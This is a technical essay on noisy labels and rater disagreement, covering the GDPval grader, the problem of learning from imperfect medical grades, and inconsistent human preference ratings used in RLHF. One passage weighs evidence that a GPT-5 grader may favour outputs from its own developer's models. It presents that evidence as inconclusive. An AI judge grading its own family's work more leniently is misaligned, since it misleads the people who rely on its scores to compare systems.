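*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether models can do professional work, using tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts compared unlabelled work products from people and models, averaging over an hour per comparison. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time, excluding 12 tasks it could not grade reliably.

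If every choice were two-way with one right answer, and errors were independent and equally common throughout, an expert's accuracy p and the grader's accuracy q would follow from two equations:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p ≈ 0.82

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.66, so q ≈ 0.75

The grader would then be about 7 points less accurate than an expert, slightly more than the 5-point gap in agreement. A perfect grader would agree with experts 82% of the time, so 71% would not be a ceiling. The bound from Xu and colleagues, which doesn't require independent errors, implies that the experts are at most 84% accurate.

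But graders could also call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. If one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. Experts would therefore also reach 71% if they gave identical verdicts 50% of the time, half agreed 42% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 8% of the time. A grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%.

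GDPval calls kappa and alpha "less directly applicable" because its scores are ordinal. This is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and ordinal alpha exist for such scores, and GDPval's own measure is linear weighted kappa without the correction for chance. The correction matters because weaker models lose most comparisons, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Ignoring ties, two experts who each chose at random, favouring the human's work 87.5% of the time, would agree on 78% of comparisons. The higher agreement reported for weaker models is therefore partly due to chance.

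The assumption of one right answer is also doubtful. Experts considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, so two of them could reasonably prefer different reports. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) challenges the usual assumption of a single ground truth. If Plank is right about tasks like these, the 71% figure partly measures shared taste, and we can't calculate accuracy from it.

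Even with one right answer, some comparisons must be harder than others. Suppose experts were always right on 42% of comparisons and tossed a coin on the other 58%. They would still agree with each other 71% of the time, but they would also be right only 71% of the time, so 71% would be the ceiling after all. Shared errors could lower their accuracy further. The experts may have recognised some models, since OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. A shared liking or dislike for AI-written work would bias them in the same direction.

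The experts' error rate probably also varied between models. If experts picked the wrong product 18% of the time, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of comparisons, more than GPT-4o did. Ties may explain some of the difference, but experts probably made fewer mistakes when the model's work was clearly worse.

Random errors also push win rates towards 50%. Under the two-way assumptions, GPT-5's win rate of 39% corresponds to a true rate of about 33%, so GPT-5 looks closer to parity with professionals than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias. If the experts' differences are legitimate, however, the 39% needs no adjustment, because it is the share of expert verdicts that favoured GPT-5.

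### When errors differ between systems

Suppose chatbot A gives acceptable replies 90% of the time and chatbot B 85%. A grader that misjudges 10% of acceptable replies and 10% of bad ones will report 82% for A and 78% for B, which keeps them in the right order. But if the grader is more lenient with B, passing 98% of its acceptable replies and 40% of its bad ones, B's score rises to 89%, ahead of A's 82%. Testing more replies would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

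GDPval's automated grader shows signs of unequal error, as it agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Morabito and colleagues also used GPT-5 as a grader, and its correlation with human scores was 0.483 for work done with Claude models but 0.179 for work done with GPT models. Neither result proves favouritism, because agreement also falls when the items are closer in quality, and a lower correlation doesn't show whether the grader's scores were too high or too low.

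Human ratings can also favour one system. Morabito and colleagues had 162 people each use one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the modest one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, even though the description had no significant effect on the quality of the work. A well-known model could therefore outscore a better one with a weaker reputation. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the models' identities or measuring users' expectations.

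However, hiding which group an item belongs to doesn't guarantee equal errors across groups. In the same study, an AI classifier labelled users' messages as collaborative or directive without knowing which description each user had read. Morabito and colleagues infer that its errors were the same in every group and could only shrink the measured differences between groups. But on one task, people who had read the flattering description wrote shorter messages. If the classifier makes more mistakes on short messages, its errors will differ between groups. A safer check is to compare its labels with human labels separately for each group.

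## Can a model trained on noisy grades do better than its raters?

Label errors often matter less in training than in testing. Wrong test labels lower the score of even a perfect model, but a model can learn the right answer from training labels that are often wrong. Suppose raters give borderline images of moderate disease the grade "moderate" 60% of the time, "mild" 20% and "severe" 20%, so each rater is wrong on 40% of them. If nothing in an image indicates how its rater erred, a model trained on enough examples will learn to predict the 60/20/20 split. The grade it considers most likely will then be "moderate", the correct grade, for every such image.

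Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed that a model can be more accurate than its training labels. They used handwritten digits, whose true values they knew. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of test digits. When they changed half of the training labels to random wrong digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it was 8.23%. Even with 80% wrong, the correct digit was still the most common label, at 20% against about 9% for each wrong digit.

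*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. With K grades, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that errors are spread evenly across the wrong grades and the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K. With five grades the limit is 80%, at which point the correct grade is only as common as each wrong one.

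The argument fails when the most common grade is wrong. If raters miss a certain kind of small lesion 60% of the time, "no disease" is the most common grade for eyes with that lesion. A model trained on those grades learns to miss it too, and more data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The missed microaneurysms in the Krause study described earlier are this kind of error.

### Random, grade-dependent and item-dependent noise

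Researchers describe label errors with an error table T, as in the Dawid-Skene method, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of true grade i is recorded as grade j. Purely random noise gives every grade the same error rate and spreads the errors evenly over the other grades, as typing errors might. Grade-dependent noise varies with the true grade. For example, raters may often record severe disease as moderate but rarely as absent. Item-dependent noise varies with the image, so a faint lesion or a speck of dust on the lens makes an error more likely. No single table can describe item-dependent noise, because two eyes with the same true grade can have different error rates.

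Most experiments add artificial grade-dependent noise to an existing dataset. Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi (2025), in *Ordinal Adaptive Correction*, use a common formula for the wrong grades:

Tᵢⱼ ∝ exp[−(i − j)² / 2σ²]

The added noise has σ = 3, which is large for the five-step retinopathy scale. With this much noise, a healthy eye is 43% as likely to be labelled proliferative (the most severe grade) as mild. Eye specialists rarely make errors that large, so results with this noise may not carry over to real grades.

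Lee, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Order Learning*, compared the effects of differently shaped noise. They added errors to the ages attached to face photographs, trained models on the altered ages, and measured the average error on new faces in years:

| Method | Treatment of order and noise | Symmetric errors | Skewed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Allows for noise, ignores order | 8.88 | 8.98 |
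| ROR-CE | Uses order, corrects the loss for noise | 3.02 | 3.66 |
| GOL | Uses order, trusts the labels | 2.67 | 3.35 |
| SOL (their own) | Uses order, allows for noise | 2.66 | 3.30 |

Ignoring order increased the error by far the most, though it probably matters less on a scale of five grades than on one with dozens of ages. Among the methods that use order, the kind of noise mattered more here than whether the method allowed for it. Skewed errors added over half a year to the average error, while SOL beat GOL, which makes no allowance for noise, by 0.01 years with symmetric errors and 0.06 with skewed ones.

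SOL assumes that a recorded grade equals the true grade plus a symmetric error, so it trains on the probability of each possible ordering of two items instead of treating the recorded order as certain. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time, one grade too high 20% of the time, and one grade too low 20% of the time. If they grade two images 2 and 3, and all true grades are equally likely beforehand, the second image's true grade is higher with probability 72%, equal with probability 24%, and lower with probability 4%.

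Lee and colleagues also tested SOL on human scores of translations, where the noise was real. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.680 with the human scores, compared with 0.645 for ordinary training and 0.660 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The gain is useful, but the test scores also came from people, so any bias the raters shared could have increased it.

### How networks memorise wrong labels

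Training changes a network's weights in small steps to bring its predictions closer to the recorded labels. Early on, the most effective changes improve predictions for many images at once, for example by making the network respond to red spots on the retina. Random errors in the labels pull the weights in conflicting directions, so their effects largely cancel. Once the network fits most of the correct labels, the wrong ones account for much of the remaining mismatch. A network with millions of weights can fit these too, by responding to details that identify a single photograph. It then reproduces the wrong grade for that photograph and may misgrade new ones that resemble it.

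To guard against this, developers can stop training when accuracy on separate images stops improving. They can also drop or down-weight the items that the model still fits badly after some training, because networks tend to fit correctly labelled items first. But models also fit rare and difficult items badly, so this second method can remove correct examples of grades that are already scarce.

A model that memorises its training labels typically has high accuracy on those labels and poor accuracy on new items. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested for this in reward models trained with ordinal feedback. As the share of corrupted labels grew, accuracy on the training labels fell, which suggests that the models were not memorising them.

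More data also helps. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one and still reached over 90% accuracy. This required a much larger dataset, since the correct labels had to outweigh the noise.

### Training on the distribution of grades

When several raters grade each image, a developer can train on all their grades instead of the majority grade. If pₖ is the share of raters who chose grade k, and fₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives that grade for image x, the loss is:

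L = −Σₖ pₖ log fₖ(x)

Training minimizes L, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the raters' shares, called soft labels. Soft labels preserve the difference between an image that all three raters called moderate and one on which they split two to one. The method assumes that the raters' disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the image. It can't correct an error that most raters make.

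*Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (Matton, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested soft labels on 214 images of vocal folds, which heavy voice use can damage. Three surgeons had rated 151 of the images as mild, moderate or severe. All three agreed on only 49% of these, and the quadratic weighted kappa between pairs of surgeons averaged 0.61.

Soft labels improved the models' confidence estimates but not their accuracy. The most accurate model was trained on ordinary labels. It matched the surgeons' most common grade 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the best soft-label model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points for the ordinary-label model and 10 for the soft-label one. Matton and colleagues calculated this gap from the share of surgeons who chose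 each grade, so it measures how well a model predicts disagreement among surgeons, not how often it is right about the patient.

### Predicting whether a grade exceeds each threshold

An ordinary classifier treats grades as names. Ordinal losses often replace the single choice among K grades with K − 1 yes-or-no questions: is the disease worse than none, worse than mild, and so on? Let yₖ be 1 if the recorded grade exceeds k and 0 otherwise, and let qₖ be the model's probability of a yes. The loss adds up the errors on all the questions:

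L = −Σₖ [yₖ log qₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − qₖ)]

The predicted grade is the lowest grade plus one step for each qₖ above 0.5. A model that grades a healthy eye as severe gets three questions wrong, while one that grades it as mild gets one wrong. Matton and colleagues combined this loss with soft labels by replacing yₖ with the share of raters whose grade exceeds k. If the three surgeons choose mild, moderate and moderate, the targets are 1 for "worse than none", 2/3 for "worse than mild" and 0 for "worse than moderate".

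Separate questions can produce contradictory answers, such as a higher probability of "worse than moderate" than of "worse than mild". A method called CORAL prevents this by using one severity score for all the questions, with a different cut-off for each. CORN prevents it by asking each question only about images that have passed the previous threshold. CORN was the most accurate model in the vocal fold study, with a kappa of 0.86. CORAL did worse, perhaps because the signs that separate normal from mild differ from those that separate moderate from severe.

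These losses assume that the order of the grades is meaningful, but they don't correct for wrong labels. The kappa of 0.86 is also weak evidence of whether the model matched the surgeons, because Matton and colleagues compare it with a human figure of 0.88 that assumes perfect agreement on the 63 images the three surgeons had not rated. These were the healthy controls and some severe cases that clinicians had picked unanimously.

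Losses that penalise distance have a further weakness at the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Suppose raters give proliferative eyes a grade of 4 in 55% of readings, 3 in 25% and 2 in 20%. The most common grade and the median are both 4, but a model trained on squared error learns the mean, 3.35, which rounds to 3. The threshold loss gives the median, so it avoids the mistake here.

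This may have affected Morrison and colleagues' Castleman disease model, which predicts a continuous score and rounds it. For enlarged germinal centres, the model gave a grade of 3 to none of the ten slides that the experts had graded 3. For increased blood vessels, it gave a grade of 0 to only one of the 18 slides that the experts had graded 0. Extreme grades were also scarce for some features, which has the same effect. The study did not compare its approach with a threshold loss.

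### Correcting the loss with an error table

If errors depend only on the true grade and the error table is known, training can correct for them even when the most common label is wrong. Forward correction converts the model's prediction of the true grade into a prediction of the recorded one:

f̃ⱼ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Tᵢⱼ

Training then compares f̃, not f, with the recorded label. Suppose raters miss disease in 60% of diseased eyes and never report it in healthy ones. Without correction, the model learns that eyes with visible disease have a 40% chance of being labelled diseased, so it classifies them as healthy. With correction, a model that assigns a probability of 1 to disease in these eyes predicts a "diseased" label 1 × 0.4 = 40% of the time. This matches the data, so training leads the model to the correct diagnosis.

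Backward correction changes the loss instead. If ℓ lists the loss for each possible label, the corrected list is:

ℓ̃ = T⁻¹ℓ

In the same example, the loss for an eye recorded as diseased becomes 2.5 times the loss for "diseased" minus 1.5 times the loss for "healthy". These weights make the loss correct on average, but large positive and negative weights can make training unstable. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which introduced both corrections, found that forward correction often works better.

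Both methods need a good estimate of T. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), backward correction estimates T from the predictions of a network first trained without correction. But in one of the 2016 tests, with heavy noise and few images per category, having to estimate T eliminated most of the gain.

Item-dependent noise is a problem even with an accurate table of error rates. Suppose raters always spot obvious disease, which makes up two-thirds of diseased eyes, but miss 60% of the faint cases. They miss 20% of disease overall, so the table applies a 20% miss rate to every diseased eye. For faint cases, the corrected model learns a disease probability of 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%. That is higher than the 40% it would learn without correction, but still not enough to call the eye diseased.

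Test results on ordinal grades are discouraging. When Guan and colleagues added an error table to a retinopathy model, its five-grade error rate rose from 21.86% to 22.76%. They had estimated the table by treating the doctors' average opinion as the truth, so it could not reveal errors the doctors shared. In the age experiments, the loss-correction method ROR-CE did worse than GOL, which treats the labels as correct, though the two methods also differ in other ways. An error table is probably worth using only when a team can estimate it from carefully adjudicated items.

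### Modelling each rater separately

Averaging raters' grades discards the information about who gave which grade. Guan and colleagues kept it by training one network with a separate set of outputs for each doctor. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and trainees. The 30 who had graded at least 1,000 images each had their own outputs, and the rest shared a thirty-first set. The loss for an image covers only the doctors who graded it:

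L = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(gᵢ | x)

Here gᵢ is doctor i's grade and pᵢ(gᵢ | x) is the probability the model gave it. For a new photograph, the model predicts the grade each of the 31 doctors would give and averages the predictions. In a second stage, the team learned a weight for each doctor, so the final prediction is Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(x). They learned the weights by using the predictions for doctors who had not graded an image to predict the grades of those who had.

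Three retina specialists had adjudicated the 3,547 test photographs, and none of the training grades came from doctors who had graded test images.

| Training method | Five-grade error |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Grades re-estimated from each doctor's apparent reliability | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs for each doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs for each doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

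Re-estimating the grades with a method related to Dawid-Skene barely helped, but giving each doctor a separate set of outputs cut the error rate by over three points. This second method needs many grades per rater and assumes that each rater's habits are stable. It can reduce the influence of an unreliable doctor, but an error that nearly all the doctors make remains in every set of outputs.

The final model may have beaten its average rater. Two experts gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most 74.4% by the bound from Xu and colleagues. The model matched 79.4% of the adjudicated grades. The comparison is loose because the test photographs may have been easier than those used to measure agreement between experts.

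Guan and colleagues also found that training on all five grades cut the error rate in deciding whether to refer a patient from 11.27% to 9.92%. Merging grades before training can therefore waste information, even when the final decision has only two options.

### Relabelling suspicious items

A developer can also use a model's predictions to correct the training labels. Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi split their data into parts and predict the grades in each part with a model trained on the others. They then move each recorded grade g some way towards the prediction ĝ:

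new grade = g + β(ĝ − g)

The step size β is larger when the model is confident and smaller for rare grades. Before each update, the method shifts the predictions to cancel the model's bias towards the middle of the scale. This shift produced most of the gain on one dataset of faces grouped by age band. With 40% of the labels wrong, the average error was 0.86 steps on the scale without relabelling, 0.84 with relabelling alone and 0.72 with the shift added.

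On retinopathy grades with 40% of the labels wrong, relabelling and removing the most uncertain items cut the average error from 0.85 steps to 0.74. Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi also report gains without added noise, and take these as a sign that the method corrects errors in the original grades. This evidence is weak for retinopathy, because in another of their comparisons ordinary training on the original grades had an error of 0.67, slightly lower than the 0.68 and 0.69 from training on the corrected grades.

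Relabelling can also reinforce an error that most raters share, because once a model has learned to miss a faint lesion, the few correct grades look like mistakes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) treats finding wrong labels as a separate problem from disagreement that reflects real uncertainty. Its method for detecting wrong labels assumes that every image has one correct grade, which is doubtful for borderline disease.

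### Have models matched or beaten their raters?

In the 2020 PANDA challenge, 1,010 teams trained models on 10,616 prostate biopsies with imperfect grades (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*). The grades for the Dutch biopsies came from routine hospital reports, and a single specialist graded the Swedish ones. Several leading teams removed or relabelled biopsies whose grades differed sharply from their models' predictions.

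The organisers then tested 15 teams' models on biopsies from elsewhere. The models' average agreement with specialists, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.862 on American biopsies and 0.868 on European ones. They agreed with specialists about as well as general pathologists did on a subset of 237 American cases (0.828 against 0.820), and better on 70 Dutch cases (0.876 against 0.765). So models trained largely on one person's grade per biopsy could agree with expert panels at least as well as practising pathologists did.

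However, the specialists on the American panel agreed with each other at 0.907, so the models had not outperformed the experts. The European result is less independent because the specialist who graded that test set alone had also labelled the Swedish training data, and the models could have gained from learning that person's habits. The American panel had no such link, so 0.862 is the better evidence.

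Bulten and colleagues did not compare the grades with patients' outcomes, so neither figure shows that the grades were right. The American panel could use a tissue stain to help settle doubtful cases on the simpler question of whether a biopsy contained cancer. The models missed 1.9% of cancers, compared with 7.3% for the general pathologists, but a typical model also wrongly reported cancer in 25% of healthy biopsies, compared with 5% for a typical pathologist.

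The 2026 retinal atrophy model of Avram and colleagues offers a more direct check of whether a model learns its graders' habits. Graders at Hadassah in Jerusalem labelled its training scans. Both they and a second group of graders then graded 200 scans from Houston, and the model's kappa was 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other. Avram and colleagues conclude that the model had not simply copied the Hadassah graders. This is reasonable, but both estimates have intervals from about 0.4 to 0.7, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference for one group.

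Equal agreement with both groups also doesn't show that the model is accurate. The two groups agreed with each other (0.65) more than the model agreed with either. The model would be less accurate than both groups if all three erred independently, but it could be more accurate than its agreement suggests if the groups shared errors through their common definition of atrophy. We can't tell from these figures which is true.

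Models can also fall short of their raters for reasons other than label noise. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial model on 20,489 eyes that field workers had photographed in Indian homes with handheld cameras. For referable disease, the model's kappa with the reference grades was 0.47, while the kappa between two human graders was 0.60. The developers had trained the model on photographs taken through dilated pupils. In this test it also received only some of the views that the graders had of each eye, and better training labels would not have supplied the rest.

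### More items or more grades per item?

With a fixed budget, a team can have many images graded once or fewer images graded several times. Guan and colleagues propose a way to compare noisy labels with clean ones. They calculate the mutual information between a label and the truth, which measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about the true grade. N noisy labels are then worth roughly this many clean ones:

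N × I(noisy) / I(perfect)

The formula predicts that 60,000 digit labels, 80% of them wrong, are as useful as 1,148 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave results similar to those from the noisy set. The agreement is good, but the task was simple and the errors were purely random.

The same calculation can guide a grading budget. Suppose five grades are equally common, and each rater picks the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. A single grade is then worth 0.24 clean labels, two grades of the same image 0.41, and three 0.54. The second and third grades add less because they partly repeat information from the first.

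| Cost of each new image | One grade each | Three grades each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 images, worth about 7,100 clean labels | 10,000 images, worth about 5,400 |
| Same as one grade | 15,000 images, worth about 3,600 | 7,500 images, worth about 4,100 |

Both rows assume a budget that would pay for 30,000 grades. Grading new images is better if the images are free, but repeating grades on the same images is better if collecting an image costs as much as grading it. This favours single grading for retinal photographs already in a hospital archive, and repeated grading for rare diseases. New images also add variety, which the calculation ignores. When Avram and colleagues increased the training set from 1,087 scans to all 3,883, the AUC on the Houston scans rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

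A team that grades most images once should still have two or more people grade some images, because single grades can't show how much graders disagree. Graders at Hadassah periodically cross-checked a random 25% of their cases in pairs, and a senior specialist settled the diagnosis when agreement fell below 80%.

The evaluation set needs different treatment because noisy test labels shrink the measured gap between models, however many items the set has. This could easily hide the gains from the remedies above, which are often only one to three points.

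Careful grading is practical here because the test set can be small. Guan and colleagues' adjudicated test set was less than 3% the size of their training set but large enough to measure an error rate of 20% to within about 1.3 points. The team can also use a second adjudicated sample to estimate an error table, choose between remedies and decide when to stop training. That sample should share no items with the final test set, because a model chosen for its score on a set of images tends to score better on those images than on new ones.

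## When raters of AI outputs disagree, is it error, indifference or a real difference of view?

Raters may disagree because they misread a reply, because they have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one, or because they want different things from a chatbot. Agreement rates such as the 71% in GDPval don't distinguish between these reasons.

To help separate error, indifference and real differences of view, researchers can ask many raters to choose between replies A and B, then ask the same raters again weeks later, when they have forgotten their first answers.

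| What lies behind the choices | Choose A | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A but errs 30% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |

When raters split evenly between two replies, they may have no preference, or they may have firm and opposite ones. The only way to tell is to have the same raters make the same comparisons again. If they differ in some stable way, they will repeat their own choices more often than they agree with each other. That difference may not be one of values, since a habit among some raters of favouring long replies would have the same effect.

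Developers usually can't run this check on existing data because the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same reply twice.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People apparently answer survey questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

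Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF has inherited the problem. In their view, developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before they decide how to combine it with other answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Example from their data | Test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
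| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | One rater gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's message | Change the order of the items, and look for scores that don't fit the content | Fix the form or screen raters |
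| Genuine preference: the answer reflects the rater's values or tastes | One rater gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement | Check that the answer survives the other tests | Train on it |

The last example shows that a genuine preference can still be unsettled. Another test is whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on constructed preferences can be defensible. Someone who chooses reply A in 75% of contexts, for example, has a weak preference for it. But they argue that a model should not learn variation that follows the wording of the question or the order of the replies. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Unstable preferences are mostly a problem for unfamiliar questions and questions about values.

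These consistency tests don't detect a rater who consistently interprets the question differently from everyone else. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. All three would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in preferences. To detect the different interpretations, a team has to interview raters about how they understood the question, or check whether groups of raters answer particular items differently.

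### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains their scores for how harmful a prompt is, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

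The PRISM count of 136 inconsistent pairs includes many that don't test consistency, because the rater was scoring two different replies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the pairs, but only 65 of those also had identical replies.

The same problem probably affects the more alarming finding that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs, where the conflict rate stays at 54% to 55% whether the prompts are identical or only loosely alike. If dissimilar prompts were causing the conflicts, closer matches should have reduced them, so differences between the replies are a more likely cause.

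The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how common they are, since the analysis covered only inconsistent ratings. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar formulas as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Some raters may have had reasons the researchers couldn't see. One rater gave a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" 100 on one occasion and 50 on another,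 and may have been reacting to the advice that came before it.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed the scores. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 people had rated, and judged three pairs to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
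|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to look for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Nearly a quarter of raters changed their scores a lot on each of the last two requests. On the security request, the changes went in both directions and the average hardly moved, so a larger panel would average most of them out. On the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points, and a new panel would probably show a similar drop.

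Whether that drop is an error depends on whether the two reactor prompts are equivalent. One is a request for ways to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A thoughtful rater might think the first sounds more like sabotage. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

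In the other four pairs, the same researcher judged one prompt plainly worse. Raters scored that prompt as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to imagine values that would produce those scores, but the rater may have confused the two ends of the scale.

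In a follow-up survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed their scores by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

### Whom does a consistency filter remove?

According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. Both figures need explanation because this analysis measured inconsistency differently.

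Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

They take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the rest.

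That figure is the gap between the two halves of the panel, so if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points, not 13.

The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to include both sets of flips, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 is 18.6% of only about 91. If there are about 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half flips about 11% of labels. Removing half of the raters at random would also flip some labels on closely divided prompts, but the study doesn't report how many.

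A more basic problem is that the ratio never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Suppose two people rate five prompts about cruelty to animals, ranging from a mild question to a sadistic request. One gives all five a 90, while the other gives 10, 30, 60, 80 and 100, in order of severity. If random sets of five scores from each rater have a variance of about 1,000, the ratio is 0 for the first rater and about 1.1 for the second. The filter would keep the first rater and remove the second, although the second drew careful distinctions and might give the same scores next month.

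So the filter can remove people with real views, including unusual ones. Someone who thinks that only a few requests on a sensitive subject are dangerous will vary her scores within that theme more than someone who objects to the whole subject. The "inconsistent" raters were also more permissive (the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases harm labels towards leniency, but it may only show that lenient raters distinguish more between requests within a theme. In the example, the rater with the higher ratio has an average score of 56 and the other has an average of 90.

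Ghafouri and colleagues also found that most raters' scores varied less within themes than in random sets, and they found no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, politics, education and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so the filter doesn't obviously target one social group. It could still exclude people with unusual views, who need not belong to a recognisable group. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

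It would be much fairer to filter raters by whether they give the same answer when shown the same item twice. This would keep consistent raters, however odd their answers, and remove a rater who scores a greeting 10 on one day and 100 on another.

### When several ratings are reasonable

A careful and consistent rater may still think that more than one rating of an item is reasonable. A comment may be an insult if its writer was serious and harmless if the writer was joking, and the instructions may not define an insult precisely enough to decide. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare the single answer such a rater gives to a forced-choice question with the rater's response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

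Suppose 100 people read a comment. 30 think "toxic" is the only reasonable label, 40 think "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. Let f be the share of this last group who pick "toxic" when they have to choose. Then:

share choosing "toxic" = 0.30 + f × 0.30

share accepting "toxic" = 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60

If 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept both, and half of those who accept both choose "toxic", then 45% of all raters choose "toxic". The majority label is "not toxic", although 60% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable. Forced choices can't reveal this, because the same 45% would appear if 45% of raters accepted only "toxic" and 55% accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can determine which labels raters consider reasonable unless the instructions tell raters what to answer when several seem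 reasonable.

Their model treats rater error separately, as a table of the chances that someone reports a response set other than the one they hold. In the example, suppose a tenth of the raters with only one label in mind misread the comment and report the other. The number reporting only "toxic" rises from 30 to 31, and the share choosing "toxic" rises from 45% to 46%. By contrast, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 60% depending on what the 30 undecided raters choose. Errors that all went in one direction would change the share more.

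In this example, the real variation is that 30 people accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 30 accept both. A forced-choice dataset mixes this variation with the slips and with f.

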